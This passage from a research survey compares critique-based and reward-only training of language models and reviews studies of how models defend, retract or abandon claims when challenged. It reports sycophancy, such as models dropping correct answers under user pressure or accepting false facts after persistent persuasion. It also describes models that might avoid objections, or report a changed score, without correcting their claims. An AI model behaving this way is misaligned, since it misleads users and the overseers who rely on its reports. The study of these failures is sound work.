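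where $R$ is the reward and $\overline{R}_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts at that question. If two of eight first attempts were right, $\overline{R}_0$ is 0.25. A correct revision gets +0.75 and becomes more likely as a first answer, while an incorrect one gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. The choice of average matters. If every revision were right and the method compared revisions only with one another, each would get 0 and the policy would learn nothing from a very successful round of criticism.

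The second method, feedback modelling, trains the policy to predict the critique. It adds the following loss to ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)$$

Here the policy $\pi$ receives a question, its own answer $y$ and an instruction to criticise the answer. The loss measures how improbable the critic's actual words are under the policy. A word that the policy gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss treats the answer as fixed, so it never directly trains the policy to answer differently.

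The table gives accuracy on the first attempt, with no critique available. "Reward only" is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method used to train DeepSeek-R1. In the next column, the learner read critiques and revised its answers during training, but learned only from the rewards for its two attempts.

| | Before training | Reward only | Critique as context | Self-distillation | Predicting the critique |
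|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| MATH500, first training set | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500, second training set | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| AIME 2024, first training set | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |

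The first three rows are puzzles that a program can generate in unlimited numbers. In Knights and Knaves, some characters always tell the truth and the rest always lie, and the solver has to work out which are which from their statements. Both new methods more than doubled the accuracy achieved on this puzzle by training with rewards alone. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise from 0.058 to 0.088 amounts to about one more problem solved.

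Giving the learner critiques as context usually left its first attempts about as good as rewards alone did. This was the result on Knights and Knaves, Shortest Path and MATH500, where the learner got better at revising its answers, but this did not carry over to its first attempts. On Binary Matrix, however, critiques as context raised accuracy from 0.125 to 0.950.

Performance may have improved more on the puzzles because the learner almost never solved them at first. Before training, it needed about 17 attempts on average to solve one Knights and Knaves puzzle, and about 1,000 for Binary Matrix. Song and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of early training, that estimating even the direction of improvement from rewards takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts, where $\varepsilon$ is the success rate. With critiques, the learner has something to learn from after every failed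 attempt. They also prove that predicting critiques changes the model's internal representations in ways that rare rewards cannot, but they do not prove that these changes lead to better answers.

### What the revised answers contain

In one training example, five islanders are each either a sage, who always tells the truth, or a fool, who always lies. Avery says that Lucas is a sage, and the learner concludes that Avery must be a sage because he has described Lucas correctly. The critic replies that this is circular, since nobody has yet established whether Lucas is a sage.

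Avery really is a sage, so the critic is challenging the learner's entitlement to a true claim. But the critic misses a plainer fault. The learner declared Lucas, Avery and Emily all sages, although Lucas says that Avery and Emily are not both sages. Anyone keeping score on the learner should have noticed that these commitments are incompatible.

The second attempt identifies all five islanders correctly. But after a long preamble about truth tables and contradictions, it lists who is a sage and who is a fool without deriving any of it, even though the critic had complained about missing support. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the attempt was rewarded anyway, and self-distillation would treat it as a good first attempt.

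The instructions for revising also rule out a retraction, because the learner must write a fresh solution without mentioning its earlier attempt or the critique. This suits the method, since the revision has to work as a reply to someone who has seen neither. But the learner never practises taking claims back, only replacing them. If Ana tells Ben the train is at 23:10 and later says 22:50 without comment, Ben doesn't know whether she has changed her mind or is talking about a different train.

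The learner also gets little practice in defending its answers, because the exchange normally ends once an answer is right and the learner revises only wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues likewise ask for revisions only when every sampled answer to a question has failed. Training that criticizes only wrong answers does little to teach a model to reject mistaken criticism. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained to respond to critiques may learn to follow them even when they are mistaken.

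### Whether the critic gives away the answer

In Song and colleagues' experiments, the critic's instructions contain the problem and the learner's attempt but no reference answer. A critic that had seen the answer could have passed it on, which would be enough to explain the gains. However, this critic has about 30 times as many parameters as the learner and can often solve the problem itself. Two of the three critiques printed in the paper contain the correct final answer.

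One example concerns Shortest Path, where the solver has to cross a grid without entering blocked squares. The learner claims that it can't move down from a certain square and concludes that no route exists. The critic says that this move is valid and that the learner gave up too early, then lists every square on the way to the destination. The learner's second answer follows that list.

This critique rejects a specific claim, gives a reason, and rejects the conclusion based on that claim. It also gives the solution, so the model could have copied the route without learning from the objection. People often correct each other this way, since the easiest way to show that a route exists is to point to it. The researchers observed that when trained with rewards alone, the model got stuck answering "infeasible" whatever the grid looked like, and either the objection or the route could have changed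 that.

Song and colleagues also ran a control that replaced each critique with one sentence marking the previous answer correct or incorrect. On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, full critiques generally produced higher accuracy on both first and second attempts. The exception was first attempts at Knights and Knaves when critiques served only as context, where the two kinds of feedback did about equally well. The researchers' explanation is that neither kind can help a first attempt much without distillation.

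The control shows that the policy learns from something in the critique besides its verdict. But replacing the critique removes the error's location, the explanation, the hints and any leaked answer together. Separating their effects would have required further controls, such as one in which the critic states its own solution and says nothing about the learner's.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to separating them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards until it stopped improving, then collected the roughly 29% of training questions that it still got wrong in all four tries. For each failure, they gave the model one of three kinds of message and asked it to try again. They also used each kind of message throughout a full training run, in which the model learned from rewards for both its original and its revised answers.

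| What the model received | Stubborn questions it then solved | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, without revisions | – | 42.7 |
| "Incorrect" | 7.1% | 44.6 |
| "Incorrect" and the right final answer | 6.9% | 45.3 |
| Step-by-step critique | 55.4% | 47.1 |

Adding the right final answer to the verdict helped no more than the verdict alone, which is odd because the model could presumably have copied it. Critiques helped far more, and a leaked final answer is unlikely to explain their gains. A critique that works through the problem step by step may still supply the missing method, though. In the formula for generating critiques, the critic receives the question and the model's answer but not the solution.

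The last column is less favourable to criticism. The message "incorrect" adds no information beyond a reward of 0, yet training with it raised the average by 2.0 points, compared with 4.4 for full critiques. A second try seems to help even without an explanation of what was wrong with the first.

The averages also give a 40-problem test the same weight as tests with many more problems. On that test, the model trained with critiques solved nine more problems than the model trained on rewards alone, and those nine problems account for nearly two thirds of its lead in the average.

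When the researchers introduced their changes one at a time, training on one randomly chosen revision added 0.6 points and choosing better revisions added 0.7. Giving extra weight to unusual wording in successful revisions added another 3.1. That weighting depends on having revisions, so part of its gain is also due to the critiques, but it is hard to say how much.

A stronger critic's knowledge can't be the whole explanation either. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1 when it criticised its own answers during training, compared with 68.3 when another model wrote the critiques and 63.8 with GRPO.

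Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a critique should help, which also shows why leaks matter. Suppose a solution has $L$ steps, with $S$ options at each, and only one sequence is right. A model that learns only whether the whole sequence was right may need on the order of $S^L$ tries. If a critic points out the first wrong step each time, the model can fix the steps in order, which takes on the order of $S \times L$ tries. If the critic also leaks the correct step, $L$ tries are enough. For five steps with ten options each, the three figures are 100,000, 50 and 5.

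Most of the saving comes from locating the error, which an attentive labeller could do without writing anything. The calculation leaves out any benefit from explaining why the step is wrong, though in practice an explanation might help the model avoid the same mistake on other questions.

### Critiques compared with scores in conversation

The benefit of critiques is less certain for the many questions that have no answer a program can check. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models on ordinary conversations and compared several kinds of feedback, all from the same judge model. The table shows average scores on tests of chat, instruction following and creative writing.

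| Feedback during training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Score based on a rubric | 40.1 | 67.1 |
| Comparison and critiques | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Comparison and critiques of several failures together | 50.2 | 69.3 |

Adding critiques to the comparison, with the method from *Critique-GRPO*, raised one model's average by a point but did not raise the other's. The last row is GOLF, the researchers' own method, which shows the policy several of its failed answers to the same question along with a critique of each. It did better on both models. But it also trains the policy to revise, and nearly half of its advantage over ordinary critiques on Llama comes from one measure, a length-adjusted win rate. It is therefore hard to tell how much the critiques contributed.

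In mathematics, a critic can point to a line that is demonstrably false. Short stories and advice contain fewer such lines, so written criticism of them may add little to what a preference between two answers already conveys.

### Criticism where nobody has made a claim

Written feedback can also improve a system whose outputs are hardly claims. In *More Than a Score*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend products based on a customer's purchase history. A second model played the customer and reviewed each suggestion, and the recommender then tried again. In one example, the recommender suggests *Twilight* to someone who has bought *The Hobbit* and two Harry Potter books. The simulated customer replies with a request for less romance and more adventure, and the recommender switches to *The Lightning Thief*.

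In one control, the reviews said only "I like it" or "I do not like it", and the recommendations were about as good as with no reviews. In another, the researchers swapped in a different customer's review of the same product, and the recommendations were worse than with no reviews. So the content of the criticism mattered, and it had to come from the customer in question. But the customer is expressing a taste, not saying that the recommender got anything wrong about *Twilight*, so it would make no sense for the recommender to defend the suggestion with evidence.

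In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use language to train controllers for simulated robots and vehicles. A program fills in templates that describe how far the task has progressed, whether a movement was good and how to adjust it. They train a language model to produce these descriptions from movements, then penalise the controller whenever its movement makes the description of an expert's movement less likely. The controller outperforms those trained on scores, although it never takes in or produces text itself.

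An improvement after written criticism is no evidence that the criticism held the learner to a claim. The arguments that language provides extra information apply to a robot arm as much as to a chatbot, because a critic can explain which way to correct a movement as easily as which line of a proof is false. Yet a robot arm that pushes a block too far has made a mistake without asserting anything.

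### Rereading an answer in light of the feedback

A policy can also learn from feedback without writing a new answer. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, have a model read the feedback and then reassess its original answer, one token at a time. If $f$ is the feedback and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, the token receives the advantage

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

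where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. In one example, the user asks for a program that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, and the model writes one that includes $n$. The feedback is "Don't include n." Most of the program is as likely after this remark as before, so its tokens get advantages near 0. The part that sets the end of the range becomes less likely. If the probability of a token there falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its advantage is $\log(0.1/0.9)$, or about −2.2.

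The model finds the faulty token, which nobody has marked, by working out what the objection applies to. This is much closer to what Ben does when Carla says "not on Sundays" and he realises which of his plans are affected. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token of a failed program the same negative number.

On a set of recent programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with this method and 41.2% with GRPO. The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback, and its advantage over GRPO grew with model size. On the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, it did worse than GRPO.

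However, most of the feedback in these experiments was error messages and successful programs rather than criticism. The error messages came from failed tests, and the programs came from other attempts in which the model had solved the same problem. After 60 steps of training, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful programs alone and 48.3% with both. On science questions and tool use, the only feedback was a successful attempt, and the method still beat GRPO by 70.2% to 66.6%. A model can evidently learn a good deal about its mistakes from a successful attempt.

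When the researchers put the model's original attempt into the instructions alongside the feedback, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%, because the model tended to repeat what it had written. Holding someone to a claim requires keeping the claim in view, but this kind of training worked better when the model considered the problem afresh and only then assessed its earlier answer.

*MulFeRL* (2026) uses self-distillation from GPT-4o's written critiques as a baseline for a method in which the policy writes new answers after reading feedback.

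Other methods keep the critique in the training example itself. Tayal and colleagues describe policies conditioned on feedback, which learn to produce a response given both the question and a piece of criticism. In one version, the criticism describes the response that the model has already given, so training raises

$$\log \pi(y \mid x, c)$$

for an answer $y$ and the critique $c$ that it received. A false answer then needs no correction before the model can learn from it. The answer "23:10" with the critique "this used the weekday timetable" is a perfectly good example of an answer that deserves that critique. After training, a developer can ask for an answer that would deserve a better one, such as "correct, and cites the Sunday timetable".

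This preserves every word of the critique, and the model may learn in detail which answers attract which objections. But the critique now describes a type of answer, and nothing in the procedure requires the model to give up 23:10. The model could use what it has learned to avoid objections without correcting its claims.

### From a critique to a single score

Even when a critique is reduced to one number, it can still help train the policy. Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token advantages in each answer, so that the policy received one number per answer, as in GRPO. This did worse than keeping the advantages separate, but it still beat GRPO. A test result gives the same 0 to a program with one misplaced symbol and one based on a misunderstanding of the task, while a score that takes the error message into account can differ between them.

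A score can also determine what the critic learns to write. In Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, the critic and the policy train together on tasks such as online shopping and household chores in a simulated home. The critic sees the score $s_0$ of the policy's first try and writes a critique. The policy then tries again and scores $s_1$. The critic's reward is

$$\log\frac{1-s_0+\eta}{1-s_1+\eta}$$

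where $\eta$ is a small constant that keeps the formula defined when the score reaches 1. Ignoring $\eta$, a critique that raises the score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.69, while one that raises it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.06, so the critic has a reason to look for the last remaining faults. With Qwen3-4B, the average result on four sets of tasks was 77.9, compared with 70.6 for GRPO.

This reward favors critiques that help the policy correct its answer, whether or not they are true. Suppose the critic correctly marks 23:10 as wrong but gives a false reason, that the line closed last year, when 23:10 is actually a weekday time. If the policy then looks again and finds 22:50, the critic still receives the full reward. An accurate critique earns nothing if the policy can't use it to correct its answer. Nothing checks whether this critic's claims are true, whereas in DeepSeekMath-V2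 another model checked the verifier's criticisms.

### Whether predicting criticism is keeping score on oneself

Feedback modelling comes closest to making the policy a scorekeeper. After training, the policy can write that a particular step in its own answer assumed what it needed to prove. In form at least, it attributes a claim to itself and denies that it was entitled to that claim. Of these methods, only feedback modelling and training on self-criticism give the policy the critic's job, much as Sellars's child eventually takes on the trainer's.

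Song and colleagues also let the trained model criticise and revise its own answers for up to five rounds, with no outside critic. Its accuracy rose over the first few rounds and then levelled off. In mathematics, rewarding a model for self-critiques that led to better second answers made little difference to how much it improved over the rounds, but adding training to predict the critic's words made a clear difference. The model seems to have learned something from the critic's words that it did not learn from the reward alone.

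But predicting what a critic will say is different from judging the answer. Jill, for example, keeps a list of Tom's claims and stars the ones he is entitled to. Tom might learn to predict her list perfectly, including the stars she removes, and still think she is wrong about boysenberries. The loss in feedback modelling rewards only predicting the critic's feedback. If the critic regularly mistakes correct Sunday times for weekday ones, the policy lowers its loss by learning to produce the same mistaken criticism of its own correct answers.

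The model also does not have to act on what it predicts. The loss holds the answer fixed, so training can affect later answers only indirectly, through parameters that the two tasks share. A model could give 23:10, predict the objection that this is a weekday time, and still give 23:10 to the next person who asks, reporting a change in the score without making it.

A defender can reply that people learn to criticise themselves similarly. A student begins by guessing what the examiner will object to and only later comes to see the objections as good ones, and nobody could say exactly when the guesses became judgements. The defender can add that when a model revises an answer using its own critique, it uses the critique as a reason to change the answer, rather than merely predicting objections.

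The comparison with the student is a good one, but it also shows what feedback modelling lacks. The student can decide that the examiner was wrong about question 3 and explain why. This requires the student's own score as well as the examiner's, and some way of arguing from one to the other. Feedback modelling supplies one critic's words and penalizes the policy for departing from them, even if the policy has come to disagree with the critic. It trains the policy to see which objections an answer invites, an ability any self-critic needs, but not to decide whether those objections are right.

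## Tests of whether trained models defend, withdraw and follow through on claims

A model that can predict objections to its answer may still handle a real objection badly. Researchers test this by asking a model a question, challenging its answer and recording its reply. If the model wrongly answered 23:10, it should withdraw that time and anything it said that depended on it when Carla produces the Sunday timetable. But it should keep a correct answer of 22:50 if she merely insists that it is wrong. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover all of these abilities, though seldom in the same experiment.

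### Sound and unsound objections

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Researchers usually measure it by how often a model changes its answer when challenged. But Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that this rate doesn't distinguish between a model correcting a mistake and one giving in to the user.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters abandoned right answers under pressure and how often they corrected wrong ones when given evidence. When a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it had answered wrongly, it received a reference note with evidence for the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers and corrected 60.7% of its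 wrong ones. Qwen3-8B abandoned only 17.1% but also corrected fewer, 53.7%. All four models corrected fewer answers when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. The evidence was the same in both cases, although a reference note may deserve a little more trust than a user does.

The team then used direct preference optimisation to train the models to keep right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers from a reference note 53.7 points less often. It had learned to ignore evidence as well as pressure. Adding pairs that rewarded updating on evidence largely fixed this case, but the combined training failed to improve both abilities in 7 of the 16 pairings of model and dataset. The training data were comparisons between whole answers, so comparisons alone can teach a model to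 resist pressure or to accept evidence if the pairs are chosen for that purpose.

How much a model can write before it settles on an answer also matters. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave four small models multiple-choice questions and met every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens in reply, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. If $a$ is the accuracy before the challenge, $k$ the share of right answers abandoned and $c$ the share of wrong answers corrected, the challenge changes accuracy by

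$$(1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

Qwen3-4B started at 66.0% accuracy. It corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by $0.34\times 0.432-0.66\times 0.136$, or about 5.7 points. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% would lose about 7.9 points. Carla gave no reason for her challenge in these tests, so the gains came from the model rechecking its own answers.

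*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less favourable result from conversational question answering, where empty challenges made models abandon correct answers and did not help them fix wrong ones. Rechecking probably helps more when a model can work out the answer than when it has to recall a name.

Objections that come with an argument are harder to resist. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) instructed seven models to write arguments for wrong answers to exam questions, then presented those arguments to the same models in new sessions. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. Telling GPT-5.1 that it had written the argument itself raised its rate to 30.4%. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, and leaving it on might have lowered these rates. They also tested no sound objections, so a low rate could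 reflect stubbornness as easily as good judgement.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) challenged models' right and wrong answers in roughly equal numbers. Models accepted a rebuttal more often when a user made it in conversation than when they were asked to compare it side by side with the original answer. They were also more likely to accept a rebuttal that included detailed reasoning, even when its conclusion was wrong. A model may therefore give in to a user's weaker argument even when it can tell which argument is better.

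Huang and Zhang tested eleven frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in about 760,000 short exchanges. Each exchange had a control without the user's objection, because models sometimes change their answers when simply asked again. On moral questions, the models that changed their answers most when a user stated the opposite opinion were not the ones that did so most when a user merely disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control after a fairly confident contrary opinion, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild dispute. On arithmetic, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Placing a written derivation in the model's earlier turn could make it more likely to keep a wrong answer as well as a right one.

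Persistent pressure can get models to abandon even very well-established facts. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors on five such facts, using pressure and general scepticism but no evidence against the facts. In one conversation, a model agreed that it and the user were friends and that friends trust each other, then accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Some of the newer models resisted for longer, but at least one approach worked against each of the five facts. The researchers were looking for approaches that worked, so their results don't show how often an ordinary user would find one.

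A model's apology is a poor guide to whether it has changed its claim. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who disputed an answer without giving evidence. About a third of the replies contained an apology, and 58.7% of those kept the original claim. Overall, models kept the claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it in 1.5%. On factual questions, about 96% of the original answers were right, so keeping the claim was usually correct, but apologising for it could lead a user to think the model had withdrawn it.

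The study also distinguished challenges to a claim's truth ("That's completely false") from challenges to its grounds ("That's baseless"). Models kept their claims more often when users attacked the grounds, by 4.8 points on factual questions and 9.4 on advice. But only 12.0% of all replies cited a named source. The models had no search tools, so they could cite sources only from memory, which is a weak way to meet a demand for evidence.

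### Whether a correction reaches the consequences

Correcting one claim should change whatever depended on it and leave the rest alone. Much of the research on this concerns knowledge editing, in which researchers change a fact directly in a model's parameters. If they edit a model to name Luke as Ana's brother, for example, the RippleEdits benchmark checks whether the change has spread correctly. *SUIT* (2025) used the benchmark to compare three editing methods on 100 facts about well-known subjects. The examples in the table are invented.

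| What the test checks | Example | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact under another name | Annie's brother is Luke | 100% | 100% | 13.1% |
| What follows logically | Luke's sister is Ana | 21.0% | 25.7% | 18.8% |
| A further fact about Luke | Ana's brother is a dentist | 48.2% | 49.7% | 25.6% |
| A description that leads to Ana | Ben's neighbour has a brother called Luke | 0% | 0% | 0% |
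| Other true answers to the question | Ana's other brother is still her brother | 100% | 100% | 7.4% |
| Unrelated facts about Ana | Ana's birthplace has not changed | 59.7% | 50.0% | 22.0% |

The two better methods reliably changed the fact, even when its subject was given another name, but the change seldom extended to the fact's logical consequences. They also damaged many facts that should have stayed the same. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that the benchmark scores only edits that pass an initial check, and each method may pass on different edits, so the exact figures need care. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports average scores below 50% for editing methods of this kind, with larger models doing better.

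However, editing a parameter differs from giving a speaker a reason. In a conversation, the correction stays in the text the model reads, so it can work out the consequences as it answers. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open models this way. In one task, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority, so the model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. If A had scored highest, the answer should have changed to A.

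The table gives average accuracy after the withdrawal, with short written reasoning in the last two columns. The other tasks involve tracking events in stories and drawing logical conclusions.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
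| Stories (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

In the candidate task, the models often dropped a conclusion because it had lost one of its supports, without checking for another. Qwen3-14B chose correctly in every case where the answer should change but in only 17.1% of those where it should stay the same. Some models also seemed to treat the candidate who had lost priority as excluded. By contrast, when Tom withdraws one reason for saying that an apple is ripe, Jill leaves the star beside the claim if he has another good reason.

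Telling models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy in the "should stay" cases by only 3.2 points on average. Training five of the models on correct answers raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. But models trained only on the candidate task improved by 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three tasks, so they may mostly have learned how that task works.

### Taking back an earlier statement

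People who find that they have said something false usually owe their listeners a retraction, even if they were honest at the time. *Honest but Wrong* (2026) describes MacFarlane's version of this norm, under which speakers must retract an earlier assertion if it is not true as assessed from their current context. A model that changes its answer without saying so has not retracted the earlier one.

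Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models retract false answers without being asked to. They kept only wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong in a separate conversation. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked about her separately. They then put the wrong answer back into the original conversation and let the model continue writing. Llama-3.1-8B retracted 25.8% of these answers on one dataset and 14.8% on another, while the other two models retracted between 1.5% and 13.2%. When models did retract an answer, they were usually right to do so. The study left out reasoning models, which interrupt and correct themselves much more often.

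Models don't always drop an answer when new information refutes it. In experiments on video understanding, *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) counted how often models repeated an answer after a new clue had ruled it out. Fourteen open models did so on 29.0% to 65.0% of these turns, and four frontier models on 14.7% to 29.4%. The frontier models switched to an answer that fitted the clues on 38.9% to 61.7% of the turns, so they sometimes replaced the old answer with another that didn't fit.

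These figures count changed answers but don't show whether a model acknowledges that it was committed to its earlier answer. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad examined this by applying Brandom's standard to one conversation with Claude Sonnet in November 2025. He asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude answered that AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort" but also carry risks, and that regulation would be better than a ban.

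Muhammad then used more loaded terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy", when asking Claude to reconsider. Claude called for stronger regulation but didn't revisit its premise that adults choose these products freely, although manipulation would undermine that premise. Finally, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude replied that this would "directly contradict" the benefits it had described, and that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe. It never said that its earlier claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude remained coherent and described how a rational speaker would revise, but did not clearly acknowledge that it was withdrawing a claim.

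The case shows that a model can discuss a revision without making one. One three-turn conversation can't show how often this happens, whether Claude would answer the same way again, or whether other models would. Claude may also have been right to be cautious, because the studies Muhammad described were hypothetical. Someone asked what would follow if a railway line had closed doesn't have to retract the claim that trains run on it. A stronger test would present real evidence, then ask a question whose answer depends on the claim about comfort, to see whether the model still relied on it.

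Muhammad accepts that the test is narrow and that many people would hedge in the same way. He replies that other people can later hold a person to what they said, whereas nothing binds Claude to its earlier statements. That may be true, but it concerns the practices surrounding Claude, and the transcript is not evidence for or against it.

### What models expect of someone who asserts

A model might fail to retract a claim because it doesn't grasp what a speaker must do when asserting something. The philosopher G. E. Moore's paradox can test this. Ana can't sensibly assert "The last train leaves at 23:10, but I don't believe that it does", although both halves could be true. By asserting the time, she presents herself as believing it, and then she denies that she does. The sentence isn't odd if she is only reading the time aloud from a worksheet before adding her own comment.

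Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models with such sentences, built from 200 simple statements. Like people, the models generally judged them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions. When the speaker was reading the first half aloud, the share judged sensible rose by 53 percentage points with the models' reasoning switched on and 40 with it off. The same change raised the share for ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. The models were therefore responding to whether someone had asserted the sentence as well as to its wording.

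But the models didn't seem to reach these judgements by thinking about the speaker. The researchers described 12 situations and asked how likely a speaker in each was to say the paradoxical sentence. Separately, they asked how likely each situation was if the speaker had said it. With reasoning on, the models often accepted a situation as an explanation after ruling out that a speaker in it would say the sentence. These mismatches occurred at rates of 27% to 58% across the four model families. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

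The team also asked the models what a speaker would say if she had good evidence that a glass walkway was safe but believed that it wasn't. The models predicted that she would say it wasn't safe, and the researchers infer that the models follow a norm of asserting what one believes rather than what one can justify. On Brandom's account, she would not be entitled to that claim. However, the question was how likely she was to say it, and frightened people do say such things, so the answer doesn't show that the models consider her entitled to it. The study also tested only how models judge other speakers, and a model that correctly judges what Ana owes Ben might still not retract false train times that it gave.

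### Comparing critiques with scores

None of these studies compares a model trained on scores with one trained on critiques. Ma and colleagues varied which behaviour the training rewarded, but not the form of the feedback. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) comes closer by training a model on disagreements it generates with itself. Judges who weren't shown the right answer graded whether the model had reasoned about a challenge. In 350 cases where the model held its position both before and after training, the share of poor-quality replies fell from 20.2% to 12.6%. Training can apparently improve how well a model defends an answer, but this result doesn't show whether written criticism does this better than a score.

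*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) compares critiques with bare challenges when a model is answering, not in training. GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" and none after a critique that didn't say its answer was wrong. The researchers attribute the loss of correct answers to the model being told of an error, not to what the critique says. With only 20 cases, the evidence is suggestive at best.

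Training on critiques makes models more accurate, but the accuracy of a model's first answers is little evidence of how it will behave when challenged. In the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, a model had to answer a question correctly before it could be challenged. Llama-3.3-70B qualified for a challenge on 80% of the questions and Qwen3.5-35B on 83%, but Llama then abandoned 75.8% of its correct answers and Qwen 17.5%. Accuracy can even rise while resistance to pressure falls. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to resist pressure, it became 2.2 points more accurate on one dataset but yielded to pressure 17.4 points more often.

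Training on critiques could even make a model worse at defending its claims, because critics in such training usually object only to wrong answers. A fair comparison would train two copies of one model on the same judgements, giving one copy written critiques and the other only scores. Researchers would then challenge both copies with sound and unsound objections, ideally when the copies' first answers were equally accurate.

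### Whether good replies could be imitation

Sambrotta would call even a perfect performance on these tests a simulation. A model's training text contains many apologies, defences and retractions, and the model could reproduce them without holding itself to anything. The apologies that Alnasser and colleagues counted fit this suspicion, as does the frequent mention of Moore. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) adds that a model's explanation may reveal little about why it changed its answer. When asked to justify harmful changes, models most often rationalised the new answer by its content. Some justifications appealed to other people's views when the prompt had mentioned nobody.

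A defender of Brandom can reply that scorekeepers assess public conduct. Ben can't look inside Ana's head. If she withdraws the 23:10, changes her advice and stops relying on that time, he has no complaint, even if she learned to do all this by copying her mother. This reply works for conduct as a whole but not for set phrases. If a model says "You're right, I apologise" and then repeats its advice to leave at half past ten, anyone can see that it has failed without looking inside it.

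Tests with matched cases are harder to pass by simple imitation. In the candidate task, a model that had only learned to change its answer whenever someone withdrew a reason would fail every case where the answer should stay the same. Many models did fail those cases, so their outward behavior was inadequate regardless of what produced it.

Yang and Jia's experiments also suggest that a model retracting an answer can be doing more than repeating a familiar phrase. They trained a probe to detect whether a model was treating an answer as correct, a signal they call the model's belief. Pushing the signal towards "incorrect" made models retract more than 70% of their answers, right and wrong alike, and pushing it the other way nearly stopped retractions. Training models to retract wrong answers worked mainly by making the signal more accurate. This links retraction to an internal assessment of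 the answer, though a sceptic can reply that an internal state also controls what a thermostat does, so the link doesn't by itself show that a model is responsible for its claims.

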